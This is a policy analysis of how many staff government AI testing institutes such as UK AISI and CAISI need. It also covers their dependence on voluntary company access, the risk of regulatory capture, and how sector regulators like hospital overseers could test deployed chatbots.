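Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, estimated the staff a public body would need by looking at nine systems for checking risky industries, most of them American. They found that public bodies do more of the checking themselves where the possible harm is severe and uncertain, the information is sensitive and the checks are expensive, and also where a few firms dominate the market. For example, public inspectors check the cybersecurity of nuclear power stations, while private firms check most radio devices and company accounts.

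They then estimated how many staff each public body would have if its industry were as large as American generative AI, which they put at $25 billion. American aviation regulators had about 1,800 people on such work, which scales down to between 600 and 900. The 1,200 people who check medical devices scale down to between 100 and 200. Only 40 people check nuclear cybersecurity, but that industry is so small that the scaled figure is 1,250 to 2,000. The figure for accounting is fewer than 30, since private auditors do most of the work.

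Stein and colleagues conclude that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of staff for AI if the risks remain high. In industries where officials examine complex products directly, such as medical devices, more than 70 per cent of the staff are technical specialists.

They call the numbers rough, and the scaling magnifies small errors. Each person at the nuclear regulator adds 31 to 50 people to the estimate, so a miscount of ten would change it by several hundred. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much testing is needed. If AI companies doubled their sales of the same models, the estimate would double too, though the testers would have nothing new to examine.

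Estimating staff numbers from the tasks gives a similar answer with fewer assumptions about other industries. Stein and colleagues expect some tests to need up to 12 people for a single threat. Suppose an institute examines 12 important models a year for six threats each, and each examination lasts two months. It would be working on two models at any time, and with 12 people per threat it would need 144 people (2 models × 6 threats × 12 people). On these assumptions, UK AISI is close to the right size for its narrow task, and CAISI is much too small.

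Governments could manage with fewer staff by delegating some of the work. Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies run the most sensitive tests, especially those that require examining the model's internals. Private firms, under public supervision, could check AI companies' management and security and run simpler tests that need only the model's answers.

### When access depends on goodwill

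In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute had not lost any expertise or offended any company, but it lost access because a foreign government objected. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute got its access back after 17 days.

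There are good reasons to expect companies to give access voluntarily in ordinary times, but those reasons are weaker in the case that matters most, when a company suspects that its new model will fail and wants to release it before a competitor does. Defenders of voluntary access usually argue that companies benefit from it. UK AISI finds faults that they can fix before a release, at no charge, and a company that lets it in looks more trustworthy. A company compelled by law might hand over the minimum and have its lawyers answer every question.

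A British law requiring access would help if a company were reluctant to give it, but less if the White House opposed it, because a company given conflicting orders by the two governments would have to disobey one of them. Britain could reduce its dependence by working with other countries' institutes, which could share results and make the same demands. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should also do more work that does not rely on early access, such as research into ways of tracing what AI agents do.

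### Testers from the industry

Hiring so many people from AI companies raises the risk of regulatory capture, because they may share the industry's outlook or hope to work there again. UK AISI's record partly eases the first worry, since its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, including those of their former employers. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. This avoided a conflict of interest, but he missed a large gain, because the company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion.

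Finding faults shows that testers are willing to look hard, but they may still overlook important harms. UK AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, which the companies themselves often discuss. Like the Illinois audits, this focus largely leaves out harms such as a language model wrongly describing a benefits claimant as dishonest.

The early American institute narrowed its agenda too. At its first public workshop in 2023, NIST proposed a working group on society and technology. Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, who attended, asked for civil-society concerns such as discrimination to be part of every group's work. She writes that the group on society instead became one on safety and security. She had campaigned for a different result, but the change of name supports her account.

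Companies also want these institutes to grow. OpenAI lobbied for a stronger CAISI, and *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, welcomed extra money for UK AISI that techUK had requested. Companies may value competent testers, or they may prefer an institute that can only advise over a regulator that can fine them. Their support is not evidence that the institute is lenient. A minister could guard against a narrow agenda by letting people from outside the industry, such as doctors and welfare lawyers, choose some of the tests.

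### What sector regulators still do not know

A hospital regulator deciding whether a chatbot may advise patients will learn little from UK AISI's tests. They may show that the underlying model refuses to help with a biological weapon, but the regulator needs to know how often the chatbot misses the signs of sepsis. That rate depends on the patients, the instructions the vendor gave the model and whether a nurse reads the advice. A central institute has the engineers to run such a test but not the medical knowledge to design it, and it does not see the deployed system.

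Giving every regulator its own testing institute would be wasteful. If 30 regulators each hired five specialists, they would need 150 in total, more than the "over 100" technical staff at UK AISI, and each group might be too small to keep its skills up to date. But if all 30 borrowed two people each from UK AISI at the same time, it would lose more than half its technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are right to warn against overstretching such institutes.

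A better division of work would leave the tools and the hardest technical problems with the central institute, and the test cases with the regulator. The hospital regulator could collect 500 anonymous patient questions and have doctors mark the dangerous answers. An engineer on loan for a month could use Inspect to run the questions through the chatbot, and teach two of the regulator's staff to repeat the test after an update. Whittlestone and Clark similarly advised starting with small projects for a particular department facing a decision.

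Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that private firms do some of the testing too. UK AISI would help set the requirements for testing AI in sensitive services, and the UK Accreditation Service, which checks other kinds of inspectors, would certify firms that met them. This would reduce the institute's workload, but the hospital regulator would still need someone on staff who could tell a good test from a bad one.

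Departments that run public services face the problem too. In late November 2026 a cyberattack took services offline at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI, though the investigation was still under way. By then UK AISI had published some of the world's best measurements of how well AI models can hack. A benefits department can use such measurements only if its staff know which of their systems are exposed and have the time and money to repair them.
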